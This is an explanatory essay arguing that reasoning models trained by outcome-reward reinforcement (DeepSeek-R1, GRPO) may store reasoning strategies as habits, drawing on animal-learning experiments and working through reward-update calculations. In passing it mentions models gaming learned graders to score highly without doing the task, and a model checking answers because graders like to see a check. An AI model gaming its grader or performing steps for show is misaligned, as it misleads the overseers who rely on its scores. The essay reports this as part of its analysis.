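# Reasoning strategies learned by reinforcement as cached habits

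## Reasoning models and the idea that thinking replaces stored answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, at length before giving a final answer. Developers make these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward signal makes the successful ones more likely. The reward also shapes the model's reasoning strategies, such as whether it solves a problem directly or tries cases, when it checks its work, which phrases it uses, and when it stops. Some of these strategies look much like habits, meaning responses that a cue triggers and that persist for a time after they stop earning rewards. This complicates the common description of reasoning models as working out each problem from scratch, where an older system would have replayed a stored response.

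### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes those probabilities, stay the same while it writes.

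A model that answers immediately has to do all its work in the internal computation before the answer's first token. A chain of thought lets a network of fixed depth run many times over its own intermediate results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) represents this as sampling a series of intermediate steps r and an answer a for a question x, with probability p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r). The second factor is the useful one because it makes the answer depend on the steps as well as the question. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add those two numbers.

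The technique began as a way of prompting models. Earlier researchers had trained models on examples with the steps written in, often by human annotators. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the same kind of reasoning by prompting large off-the-shelf models, without changing their parameters. Reasoning models produce the steps without the special prompt. The first was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* As of late 2026, such models do research-level work. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one shot. Agents also use these models. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model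 plus a "harness", a program that loops the model through reasoning, acting and observing what happened.

Researchers still disagree about how closely the written steps match the computation that produces the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks the text works more like mumbling to jog one's memory than a record of reasoning.

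### Training a reasoning model

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Like all these models, it began with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. The base model had therefore been trained on many worked solutions, and could produce plausible attempts of its own, before reinforcement learning began.

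The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. The model learns by imitation, so it picks up the style of the examples as well as their content. DeepSeek worried that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that copies them may never learn that these steps help.

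For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company therefore skipped this stage and went straight to reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's answer with the known solution. For coding problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. The model made 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each question, each running from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. Every training step used 32 questions, so 512 rollouts, and training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million rollouts. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scored each rollout against the others on the same question and shifted the model towards the better ones.

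The model also received a format reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade the answers or the steps, because a model under heavy training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without doing the task. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer and began to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

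This kind of training can only work with what the base model already produces some of the time, so that model has to be a decent guesser. Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if every attempt at a question fails, there is no learning signal.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in more stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, the developers sampled many responses, kept the best, mixed them with material unrelated to reasoning, and fine-tuned again on the combined set, which had about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*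 (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models. A strategy in a finished model may therefore come from the examples, the reward, or both, and examining the model will not always show which.

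### Means, ends and stored worth

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to something else, and terminal value when it is wanted for itself. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a person who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to a supermarket that has some. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out, because the keys were useful only for getting the chocolate.

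An ideal decision-maker would never need to store a value for car keys. It would list its possible actions, estimate how likely each is to bring about each outcome, weight the outcomes by how much it wants them, and choose the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, a sister with pneumonia survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. If her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. The calculation assigns no value to penicillin itself, so if the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would immediately prefer to withhold it.

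Evaluating every possible plan takes too much computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A practical planner notices that one state usually leads to another that it wants, and starts treating the first as worth having. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as this kind of computational shortcut, and adds that "you sometimes have to toss away the cached value" and work out the real one. For example, getting into the car is normally a good step towards reaching the supermarket, but not if it means ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

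Some reinforcement learning systems literally store such values. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) gives the example of Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which an agent keeps a number, the Q-value, for each action in each situation. After every action, the agent moves that number part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the best Q-value available in the next situation, which is usually discounted for delay. Ordering an ice cream brings no immediate reward, but it acquires a high Q-value because of what follows. The agent can then choose the action with the highest Q-value without working out again what ordering leads to. If the shop starts serving empty cones, the Q-value for ordering stays high until enough unrewarded orders have lowered it.

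People do something similar over a lifetime. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, but that people come to want it for itself, sometimes more strongly than they want to spend it. He did not consider this a mistake, because he thought the money had changed from a means into an end that was part of the person's happiness. He distinguished this from cases where "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself", and the pursuit continues without an end.

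The difference affects what fresh thinking can repair. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a small mathematical example of an agent that has come to value a means as an end. The agent moves between three states. In the common state it earns nothing and usually waits a long time before it can move on. The next state is the means, where it loses 1 for every step it stays. From there it can move to the end, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, a little under 1 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

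Suppose the agent's reward function wrongly assigns a reward of 5 to the means, a twentieth of the reward for the end. By that measure, staying at the means forever yields 5 per step, while the full circuit yields about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Its planning is perfect, so thinking longer would only confirm the choice, because the error is in the reward function it plans with. Replanning can correct an outdated estimate of how useful a means is, but only if the agent still has the right ends.

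### The case for working things out anew

With that condition in place, the optimistic view of reasoning models is fairly strong. An agent that can only react has to rely on stored answers, in the form of learned reactions or stored values. Millidge (2022), in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, calls this amortized optimization, in contrast to direct optimization, which computes a response on the spot. An agent that can reason at length can instead state its goals and what it knows of the situation, and work out what to do from those. When the facts change, its reasoning changes too, as with the car keys. Such an agent would need goals, some knowledge of how the world works and the skill to connect the two, but could do without most of its stored judgments about how to reach those goals. It should also cope better with situations its training never covered, where a stored judgment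 is least likely to be right.

Deliberative alignment, a safety method that Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, builds on something like this idea. It trains a model to identify the policies relevant to a request and reason over them before it responds. Developers hope this will produce safer responses than a trained reflex to refuse. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the training procedure. First, a reasoning model receives the policies alongside each prompt and writes a chain of thought and a response. Fine-tuning then teaches a model to produce similar reasoning, and further reinforcement learning often follows. The model may well reason anew about each request, but it does so in a way it learned during training.

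### The commuter's morning routine

The same gap appears in ordinary life. A commuter with no fixed route to work, for example, works out how to get there anew each morning by checking the traffic, weather and roadworks and comparing her options. She takes the tunnel when the bridge closes and goes back to the bridge when it reopens.

Yet she always plans in the same way. She opens the same map, lists the driving routes, ranks them by travel time, checks the traffic report a second time and leaves, though the second check has not changed her mind in years. She settled into this procedure when there was no railway station near her house. There is one now, but she never considers the train because she starts by listing driving routes. She works out her route anew each morning without examining the old procedure she uses to find it.

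In a reasoning model, the answer corresponds to the route and the reasoning strategy to the procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* states that nobody taught the model how to reason and that it picked up its strategies through reinforcement learning. Kambhampati objects, as Science News reports, that the reward goes to every token in a successful attempt, including tangents and dead ends. When the answer is right, a check that made no difference is rewarded along with one that fixed a mistake. Hu and colleagues conclude from their survey that base models already have the basic reasoning abilities and that reinforcement learning teaches them when to use them. If that is right, the reward stores the decisions about when to list, compare and look again, which are the ones the commuter never reconsiders.

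Aronowitz gives a philosophical example similar to that of the commuter. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household, later became an atheist, and now sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" She weighs the options by her present values, but the options themselves come from her old ones, and a different question, such as spicy or not spicy, might have led to a different meal. Aronowitz argues that the old values persist in this way of dividing the possibilities. Redividing them every time one's values change would take a lot of effort, so the lag may even be sensible for a mind with limited capacity. Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has tested whether people's past values shape how they now divide up their options.

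A learned way of reasoning can still be a good one. Long addition is also a stored procedure, and its age doesn't make the sums it produces out of date. The commuter might notice the new station one morning and change how she plans. Similarly, a reasoning model can write, midway through a problem, that there may be an easier method, though training may have made that remark likely too. It is therefore unclear whether a reasoning model that works out its answer anew has stopped relying on stored answers, or whether what it stores is now a way of working, fixed as a habit by past reward.

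## What makes a way of reasoning a habit

A reasoning model that checks every answer may do so because checking still helps, or because checking earned rewards in training and now happens automatically. On most problems, the model's behavior would look the same in either case. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with rats that pressed levers for food, and devised experiments to distinguish habits from actions performed for their results. Much of their approach also applies to reasoning models, though it helps to specify first what such a model could have stored.

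### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization means working out each response on the spot. A chess program that does this builds a tree of possible moves and replies each turn, evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the most promising move. It needs only the rules of chess and a lot of computation, and it generally plays better with more time.

Amortized optimization does the heavy computation in advance. Developers collect many situations x, each paired with a good solution θ, and adjust the parameters of a function f until f(x) is close to θ on average across the collection. A new situation then requires only one evaluation of f. An amortized chess player would have to learn from millions of games, but could then choose a move almost at once. In a position unlike any in its training, the quality of its move would depend on how well f generalized, and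 extra time would not help because there is no search to extend.

Many strong programs combine amortized computation with search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and then searched among the suggestions. A reasoning model also combines the two, though they are less clearly separated. It produces each token with one pass through a trained network, which is amortized, but a few thousand tokens in a row can amount to a search, as when the model tries a substitution, makes no progress and tries another.

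The word "amortized" comes from research on probabilistic inference, or working out how likely something is given the evidence. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that most standard inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. People don't seem to work like this. Someone may struggle to find the dalmatian in a famous puzzle picture, but after finding it once, they see it immediately every time. Amortized inference saves earlier results for reuse, which spreads the work of one computation over many related questions.

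To look for such reuse, Gershman and Goodman showed 146 people a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if his superior had stayed loyal. The simple question was whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what his two subordinates had done. The harder question was about the general at the top, and the answer to the simple question could be a step towards answering it. When the simple question came first, people's answers to it helped to predict their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came second, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the simple one. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that people can reason about a new question and still take part of the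 answer from memory.

### Values, responses and procedures

An agent can store at least three kinds of thing for later use. An office worker deciding where to have lunch may have stored a value, such as a general sense that the corner café is good. She can compare that with her opinion of the noodle bar, and a few bad meals at the café will lower it. She may have stored a response, so that she turns left towards the café on leaving the building, even when she meant to go to the bank. Or she may have stored a procedure, such as reading the menus in the windows and buying the cheapest hot dish. The procedure gives her soup on Monday and curry on Tuesday because the menus change, but she may still be following it years after a pay rise has made the price unimportant.

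A reasoning strategy is a procedure that something has to start, which could be a stored value or a stored response. In DeepSeek-R1, it looks more like a response. After GRPO training, the model has no table of action values, but it tends to follow certain text with certain other text, such as "let me check". Its internal activations might still contain something like a value, but the training method does not require one.

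### Model-free and model-based control

Psychologists often describe habits with a distinction from reinforcement learning. A model-based agent has a model of its environment, meaning a representation of what its actions lead to (nothing to do with language models). A model-free agent has only stored values. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, write the model-based value of taking action a in situation s as

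Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

Here T is the probability that the action leads to a new situation s′, R is the reward for getting there, and the last term is the value of the best action available next. The sum runs over all the situations that might follow. A model-free agent skips this calculation and adjusts a stored number after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

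Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the number moves. This is the Q-learning rule from the ice-cream example. The rule does not use T, so the agent needs no record of where its actions lead.

Suppose pressing a lever always gives a rat a food pellet worth 1, and then the pellet becomes worthless. A model-based rat recalculates the value of pressing from the new reward and immediately gets 0. A model-free rat still has a stored value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one unrewarding press lowers that value to 0.9, and after ten it is still about 0.35.

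Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, asked why a brain would use both methods, which they called tree search and caching. Tree search makes good use of limited experience, but errors build up with every step it looks ahead. Caching learns slowly but then takes almost no computation to use. They proposed that the brain follows whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate for an action. In one simulation, a rat had to press a lever and then go to a food tray. Early in training, tree search gave the less uncertain estimates for both actions. Caching eventually did so for the lever press, which took an extra step of search to evaluate, but not for going to the tray. On this view, a habit is often a sensible way to save effort. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits,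 and Theory of Mind*, agree, and add that habits characteristically fail when an agent knows about a change in its environment but has not yet experienced it directly.

### The rat and the lever

A devaluation test creates that situation. Gershman and colleagues describe a classic version by the psychologist Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for food, some with moderate training and others with extensive training. Next, while the lever was out of reach, the experimenter paired the food with illness, so that the rats associated the two. When the lever was returned, the moderately trained rats left it alone, but the extensively trained rats kept pressing it.

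Daw and colleagues explain that experimenters normally withhold the food during the final stage of such a test, so that the animal cannot discover at that point that pressing the lever now brings something unpleasant. It has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings food and that the food makes it ill. Tree search can do this, but a cached value cannot because it records only how good pressing has been and nothing about the food.

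Long training does not always produce a habit. Daw and colleagues report that when rats could take two different actions for two different foods, even extensively trained animals stopped working for a food that had lost its value. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, also stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect, making even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. The two kinds of control therefore seem to depend on partly separate brain regions.

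The contingency test breaks the connection between the lever and the food but leaves the food as attractive as ever. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes contingency as a comparison between the probability of an outcome when the animal acts and the probability when it does not. If food arrives just as often without a press, the contingency is zero and pressing gets the rat no extra food. Drummond and Niv (2024) connect both tests with an old dispute between the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike. Tolman thought that animals learn which outcome an action produces, in which case they should respond to either change. Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and such a link contains no information about the outcome.

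Both tests show only that an animal is not acting for the sake of the outcome, and psychologists infer from this that it is acting from habit. But an animal that had failed to learn about the illness would also keep pressing.

### Chains of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed instead that a habit is a chain of actions that a person selects and runs as a unit. In their example, someone compares two restaurants and picks the one across the road. The decision sets off a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out, and the person deliberates again over the menu on the other side. The person needs no stored value for looking left. Each action in the chain follows the last without waiting for feedback.

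They tested the idea with 15 people, who each played 270 rounds of a game. In each round, a player pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed a key again to play that machine for money. Each key led to its usual machine 70 percent of the time and to the other one 30 percent of the time. Suppose a player presses the left key, gets the machine that usually follows the right key, and wins. A planner would press the right key next, because it is more likely to bring up the winning machine. A player relying on cached values would press left again, because pressing left has just led to a win. Real players showed both patterns, which earlier researchers had attributed to a mixture of planning and caching.

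Dezfouli and Balleine noticed that a player who planned in whole chains, such as "left, then right", would also repeat the left key after that win. So they looked at rounds in which the player faced a different machine from the one in the previous round. After a win, players who repeated their first key also tended to repeat their second, even though it now operated a different machine. A cached value for a key on one machine gives no reason to press that key on another, but a player following a chain would press it anyway.

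Both accounts may be right. Morris and Cushman noted that in the original game every win looked the same, so a player running a chain could learn that the chain had won without tracking which machine it went through. They replaced wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5, which drifted separately for each key on each machine. A player planning in chains should then return to the particular machine that had given a good score. Yet after a good score, their 96 players were still extra likely to repeat the first key, whichever machine it had led to, and chains could not explain this. They also showed signs of chaining, including faster second choices when they repeated a rewarded pair. Morris and Cushman leave open whether model-free learning describes habit or some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

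The chain account extends easily to reasoning. A model might choose a suitable strategy for a problem and then carry out its steps without adjusting to the results of the early ones. The choice of strategy would then be flexible, but its execution would be habitual.

### Habits of thought

A reasoning strategy consists of mental acts, such as setting a goal or thinking of an option, and these can be habitual just as physical acts like pressing a lever can. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) mention someone who checks the traffic out of habit because it helps in planning a route. They also describe a journalist who pursues much the same goals every day, such as obtaining interviews. The journalist can select that goal from habit because it stays worthwhile from day to day, but getting an interview with a president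 takes a different plan from getting one with a dissident.

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested whether people select goals in this way. In Kool and colleagues' description, players chose between two actions from a set of four. Each action usually led to either a blue or a red state, but every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state. Suppose a player takes action 1, which usually leads to blue, but lands on green and receives a reward. A planner should ignore this reward, because green is equally likely whatever the player does. Yet the reward affected how often players later chose action 3, which also usually led to blue. Since actions 1 and 3 had only their goal in common, the reward must have reinforced choosing blue as a goal.

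Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, studied how options come to mind. They asked people to imagine having just had dental surgery and having to avoid food that was moist, chewy or seedy. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook, and then listed every dish that had occurred to them. They rated 66 percent of those dishes above the midpoint for how much they liked them in general, but only 49 percent for suitability that night. Of the dishes they chose, 85 percent were above the midpoint for suitability. Participants had largely thought of dishes they had enjoyed in the past, and then chose among them based on the dietary restrictions.

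Other experiments controlled the stored values more closely. In one, people learned that each month of the year was worth a certain number of points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the instructions stressed that the points were irrelevant. High-scoring months still came to mind more often, though the points had no detectable influence on the final choice. The effect was small, and it did not appear when people had lost points for the months instead of earning them. A more striking result came from asking people which meal they would least want someone to cook for them. They thought of dishes they liked over six times as often as people naming the meal they most wanted thought of dishes they disliked. All these results depend on people's memory of what crossed their minds, which may be imperfect.

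These results come close to the experiment that Aronowitz found missing, which would test whether old values shape how people now divide up their options, as in Masha's choice between meat and dairy. They differ slightly in that they concern which options people think of. The habit is also usually useful. Morris and colleagues simulated agents choosing among 1,000 possible actions whose past values only partly predicted their present ones. The agents did best when they used past values to shortlist between 2 and 12 actions and evaluated only those.

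Even the decision to think hard may depend on past reward. Kool and colleagues report that people plan more when a game offers larger prizes, but only if planning earns more in that game. They suggest that the brain keeps updating a value for each way of deciding, based on the rewards it has brought and the effort it has taken. If so, people learn when to deliberate much as a rat learns to press a lever.

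### Three questions for a reasoning strategy

This research suggests three questions about a reasoning model's strategy: whether a surface cue triggers it, whether it persists when it no longer helps, and whether telling the model that it no longer helps is enough to change it or only retraining will.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) note that in most modern psychological accounts, the context directly cues a habitual response. They give the example of a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. To test for such a cue in a language model, a researcher can change a problem's wording and keep its logic, or keep most of the wording and change the logic. If the model starts a long search through cases when a problem includes the phrase "find all solutions", even where one line of algebra would do, but not when the phrase is removed, the phrase is probably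 the trigger. A cue alone is weak evidence of a habit, because any useful strategy has to start in response to something, and a good cue still indicates when the strategy will work.

Researchers can test for persistence by adapting both animal experiments. For devaluation, they can make the result worthless, for example by telling the model that the user needs only a rough estimate, and see whether it still works out four decimal places. They can adapt the contingency test by keeping the right answer valuable but setting tasks where the strategy doesn't affect whether the model gets it, then checking whether the model still uses the strategy. People can fail tests of this kind too, as they did in Abraham Luchins's water-jar puzzles when they kept using a long method although a short one would do.

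A sentence in the prompt can tell a language model about a change, much as the rats in Adams's experiment learned about the food away from the lever. The sentence should state a fact, such as "a calculator has already confirmed this sum", and leave the model to draw the conclusion. An instruction not to check is a weaker test, because a model can follow it without working out whether checking is useful.

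A model may also carry on because it missed the fact or did not believe it, so researchers should confirm that it can at least report the fact when asked. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) describe a similar problem in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, where they simulated an agent that saves and reuses the results of its own deliberation. The agent can return to deliberating when it recognizes that circumstances have changed, but it repeats outdated behaviour when it fails to notice. They compare this with an experienced driver who brakes without thinking until the pedal makes a loud noise, and then pays full attention. A strategy that stops as soon as the model registers a change is therefore a mild habit at most, while one that continues after the model has correctly described the change is much more like the extensively trained rat's lever pressing.

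### Long division and an outdated checklist

Long division is a stored procedure for computing new answers. To divide 952 by 7, a pupil finds that 7 goes into 9 once, with 2 left over. She brings down the 5 to make 25, which 7 goes into three times with 4 left over, then brings down the 2 to make 42, which 7 goes into six times. She can get the answer, 136, even if she has never seen the problem before. Whether she is acting from habit depends on when she uses the method.

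The division sign probably triggers the written method, but that doesn't show the method is a habit, because the sign is usually a good reason to divide. A problem like 7,000 ÷ 7 is a better test, since the answer is obvious and the written method only takes longer. The pupil might also learn that the answers are at the back of the book, or that her teacher only wants to know whether the result is more than 100. If she still divides digit by digit in these cases, the method has become a habit. If she drops it, she was using it as a tool, even if she carries out the steps automatically once she starts, like the person crossing the road.

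Suppose a clerk in an accounts office follows a checklist that includes comparing the total on each invoice with the total in the computer. This step used to catch typing errors, but the office has since bought software that copies the totals across automatically and never gets them wrong. The clerk still compares the two numbers every time. She reads them and would notice a difference, so her check is a fresh examination of present evidence. But it fails the contingency test, because the accounts would be equally accurate without it.

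Her behaviour alone does not show why she continues. She may not have heard about the software and be acting reasonably on an outdated belief. Her manager may insist on a complete checklist, which gives the check a new purpose. She may doubt that the software is as reliable as its makers claim, which makes a quick check a reasonable precaution. The word *habit* clearly fits only if she knows that the check cannot help, has no other reason for it and does it anyway. The same alternatives apply to a reasoning model that keeps checking its answers. It may lack the relevant information, or it may have learned that users and graders like to see a check.

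### Testing a model that does not learn as it works

A rat continues to learn during a test, so even an extensively trained rat would slow down after enough unrewarded presses. A language model's habits don't fade this way, because its weights stay fixed in use. After a million pointless checks, it is exactly as likely to check its next answer, given the same prompt, as it was at the start.

Researchers can instead test whether the strategy persists across prompts. They can give the model many problems on which the strategy cannot help, each in a new conversation, and compare how often the strategy appears there with how often it appears on problems where it does help. They need many attempts at each problem because a model samples its tokens at random and may check on one attempt but not the next. They need new conversations because the model's earlier text affects what it writes later.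 In one long conversation, the model might stop checking because ten earlier checks had found nothing. That would show how the model responds to evidence in its prompt, and the checks would return in a new conversation.

Researchers can approximate watching a habit fade by training the model further with a reward that no longer favours the strategy and counting the training steps until the strategy disappears. Developers who save copies of a model during training could also compare early and late ones, as Adams compared moderately and extensively trained rats. However, the late copy would also be better at reasoning, so the comparison would need problems that both copies can solve.

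## How outcome rewards select a reasoning strategy

A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so any habit in its reasoning must form during training. GRPO changes how often a strategy, phrase or check appears, even though it never grades any of them separately. A short calculation shows whether each becomes more or less common.

### What GRPO does to one feature of the text

A rollout either has or lacks a given feature, such as the phrase "let me check" or a list of cases. Suppose the model makes G rollouts on a question and n of them succeed, and the feature appears in k+ of the successes and k− of the failures. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is n/G. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, so every success scores 1 − n/G and every failure scores −n/G. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse this form of the algorithm in *Weight Ensembling Improves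 Reasoning in Language Models*. The usual version also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which changes the size of an update but not its direction.

The update makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive score more likely, and those of a rollout with a negative score less likely. To find the effect on the feature, treat its presence as a single choice that the model makes with some probability. The total push on that choice is the sum of the scores of all the rollouts that contain it:

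k+ × (1 − n/G) − k− × n/G = [n(G − n)/G] × [k+/n − k−/(G − n)]

Rollouts without the feature need no separate term, because the scores in a group add up to zero. The factor n(G − n)/G is the same for every feature. It is largest when half the rollouts succeed. It is zero when they all succeed or all fail, so the model learns nothing from that question. Features differ in k+/n − k−/(G − n), the share of successes that contain the feature minus the share of failures that do.

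Suppose a model produces eight rollouts, four of which succeed, and "let me check" appears in three of the successes and two of the failures. The update to the phrase's probability is proportional to the difference between those two shares, 3/4 − 2/4 = +0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write the phrase.

The reason for the difference doesn't affect the calculation. The checks may have caught mistakes in all three successful rollouts, or the model may tend to write "let me check" after reaching a tidy answer, and tidy answers are usually right. The push is +0.25 either way, so a feature only has to correlate with success, not cause it, to be reinforced.

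The same eight rollouts also give a contingency like the one psychologists calculate for a rat pressing a lever. Three of the five rollouts with the phrase succeeded, compared with one of the three without it, so the difference in success rates is about 0.27. This difference always has the same sign as GRPO's push. An experimenter can also test whether pressing matters by delivering food without a press, but GRPO has no equivalent test because it has no rollouts in which only the check has been removed.

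Because GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, a phrase that appears mostly on easy questions gets no credit for their being easy. Chance correlations between a phrase and success also tend to cancel out over many questions. If five of eight rollouts contain a useless phrase and four of the eight succeed, the phrase has a 43 percent chance of appearing in three successes and two failures, and the same chance of appearing in two successes and three failures. But stable correlations add up, so a phrase that reliably follows tidy answers gains a little credit on question after question. An experiment with loan applications produced leftover phrases much like this.

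On hard problems, though, the useful steps may correlate best with success. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports training on the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A measure of how much the answer depends on the written reasoning rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. An attempt that skips the useful steps on such a problem will usually fail, so the reward favors attempts that include them.

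### Direct solving against solving and checking

A response's strategy affects everything that comes after it. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared models before and after training on number puzzles, long sums and difficult problems adapted from MATH. For the puzzles and the MATH problems, they used another language model to sort the responses by strategy. They measured each strategy's success rate by giving the model the beginning of a response that followed the strategy and letting the model finish. Training shifted the models towards the strategies that succeeded most often. The success rates of the strategies themselves sometimes barely changed, most clearly in the number puzzles.

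They then described this mathematically. In their model, a system faced with a question first picks a strategy r and then produces an answer, which is right with a probability that depends on r. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. At the optimum,

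final probability of r ∝ starting probability of r × exp(success rate of r / β)

Suppose a model solves a problem directly in 70 percent of its attempts, with a success rate of 0.80, and solves and then checks in the other 30 percent, with a success rate of 0.85. The ratio of checking to direct solving starts at 0.3/0.7, and training multiplies it by exp(0.05/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.65, and the model checks in 41 percent of attempts after training. With β = 0.01, the multiplier is about 148, and the model checks in 98 percent. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value, which would nearly eliminate direct solving.

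In the example where checking reaches 98 percent, the model's overall success rate rises only from 81.5 to about 84.9 percent, so a small advantage can produce a nearly universal habit. The result also depends on how often the model checks at the start. If it had begun by checking only once in a thousand attempts, the same training would have raised checking to just 13 percent.

The formula applies to each question separately, so in principle a model could learn to check only where checking helps. But a network shares its parameters across all questions. If it does not distinguish between questions well, it will probably learn a strategy that is reinforced on most training questions and also use it on questions where it is useless.

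The formula does not include response length, so the model would still check in 98 percent of attempts even if checking made every response ten times longer. A pure outcome reward does not favor shorter responses, except when a rollout reaches its maximum length before it has an answer. Developers can change this by adding a length penalty.

The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed during training. Chen and colleagues justify this by arguing that a model can learn which strategy to choose much more easily than it can get better at carrying one out. This is reasonable for their number puzzles, but models also get better at carrying out a strategy, as several of the experiments below show.

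Even when an optimum exists, training may not reach it soon. Suppose a model starts with three strategies: solving and checking (5 percent of attempts, success rate 0.85), direct solving (70 percent, 0.80) and guessing (25 percent, 0.40). Its average success rate is about 0.70. Without a penalty, the expected push on a strategy is its share multiplied by its advantage over the average, or about 0.007 for checking and 0.068 for direct solving. At first, direct solving grows so fast that it takes share from checking as well as from guessing, even though checking has the highest success rate.

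Chen and colleagues prove that a model quickly settles on the best strategy once its average success rate exceeds the success rate of every other strategy (0.80 here). Reaching that point can take extremely long if the model rarely uses the best strategy at first. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so a model may finish with a strong habit of using its second-best strategy. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples can shorten the process because it moves the model's mix of strategies towards the mix in the examples.

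### Why equally good strategies do not survive together

If two strategies succeed equally often, Chen and colleagues' formula multiplies both by the same number, so their proportions don't change. This result depends on the penalty, and Dang and colleagues examined what happens without it.

In a group of eight rollouts, a model might solve a problem five times with algebra and twice by trying cases, and guess wrong once. The average reward is 7/8, so each success scores 1/8 above average. The total push is 5/8 for algebra, 2/8 for trying cases and −7/8 for guessing. Algebra and trying cases both worked every time, but algebra gains two and a half times as much because the model used it more often. Algebra will then probably appear even more often in the next group, and gain more again.

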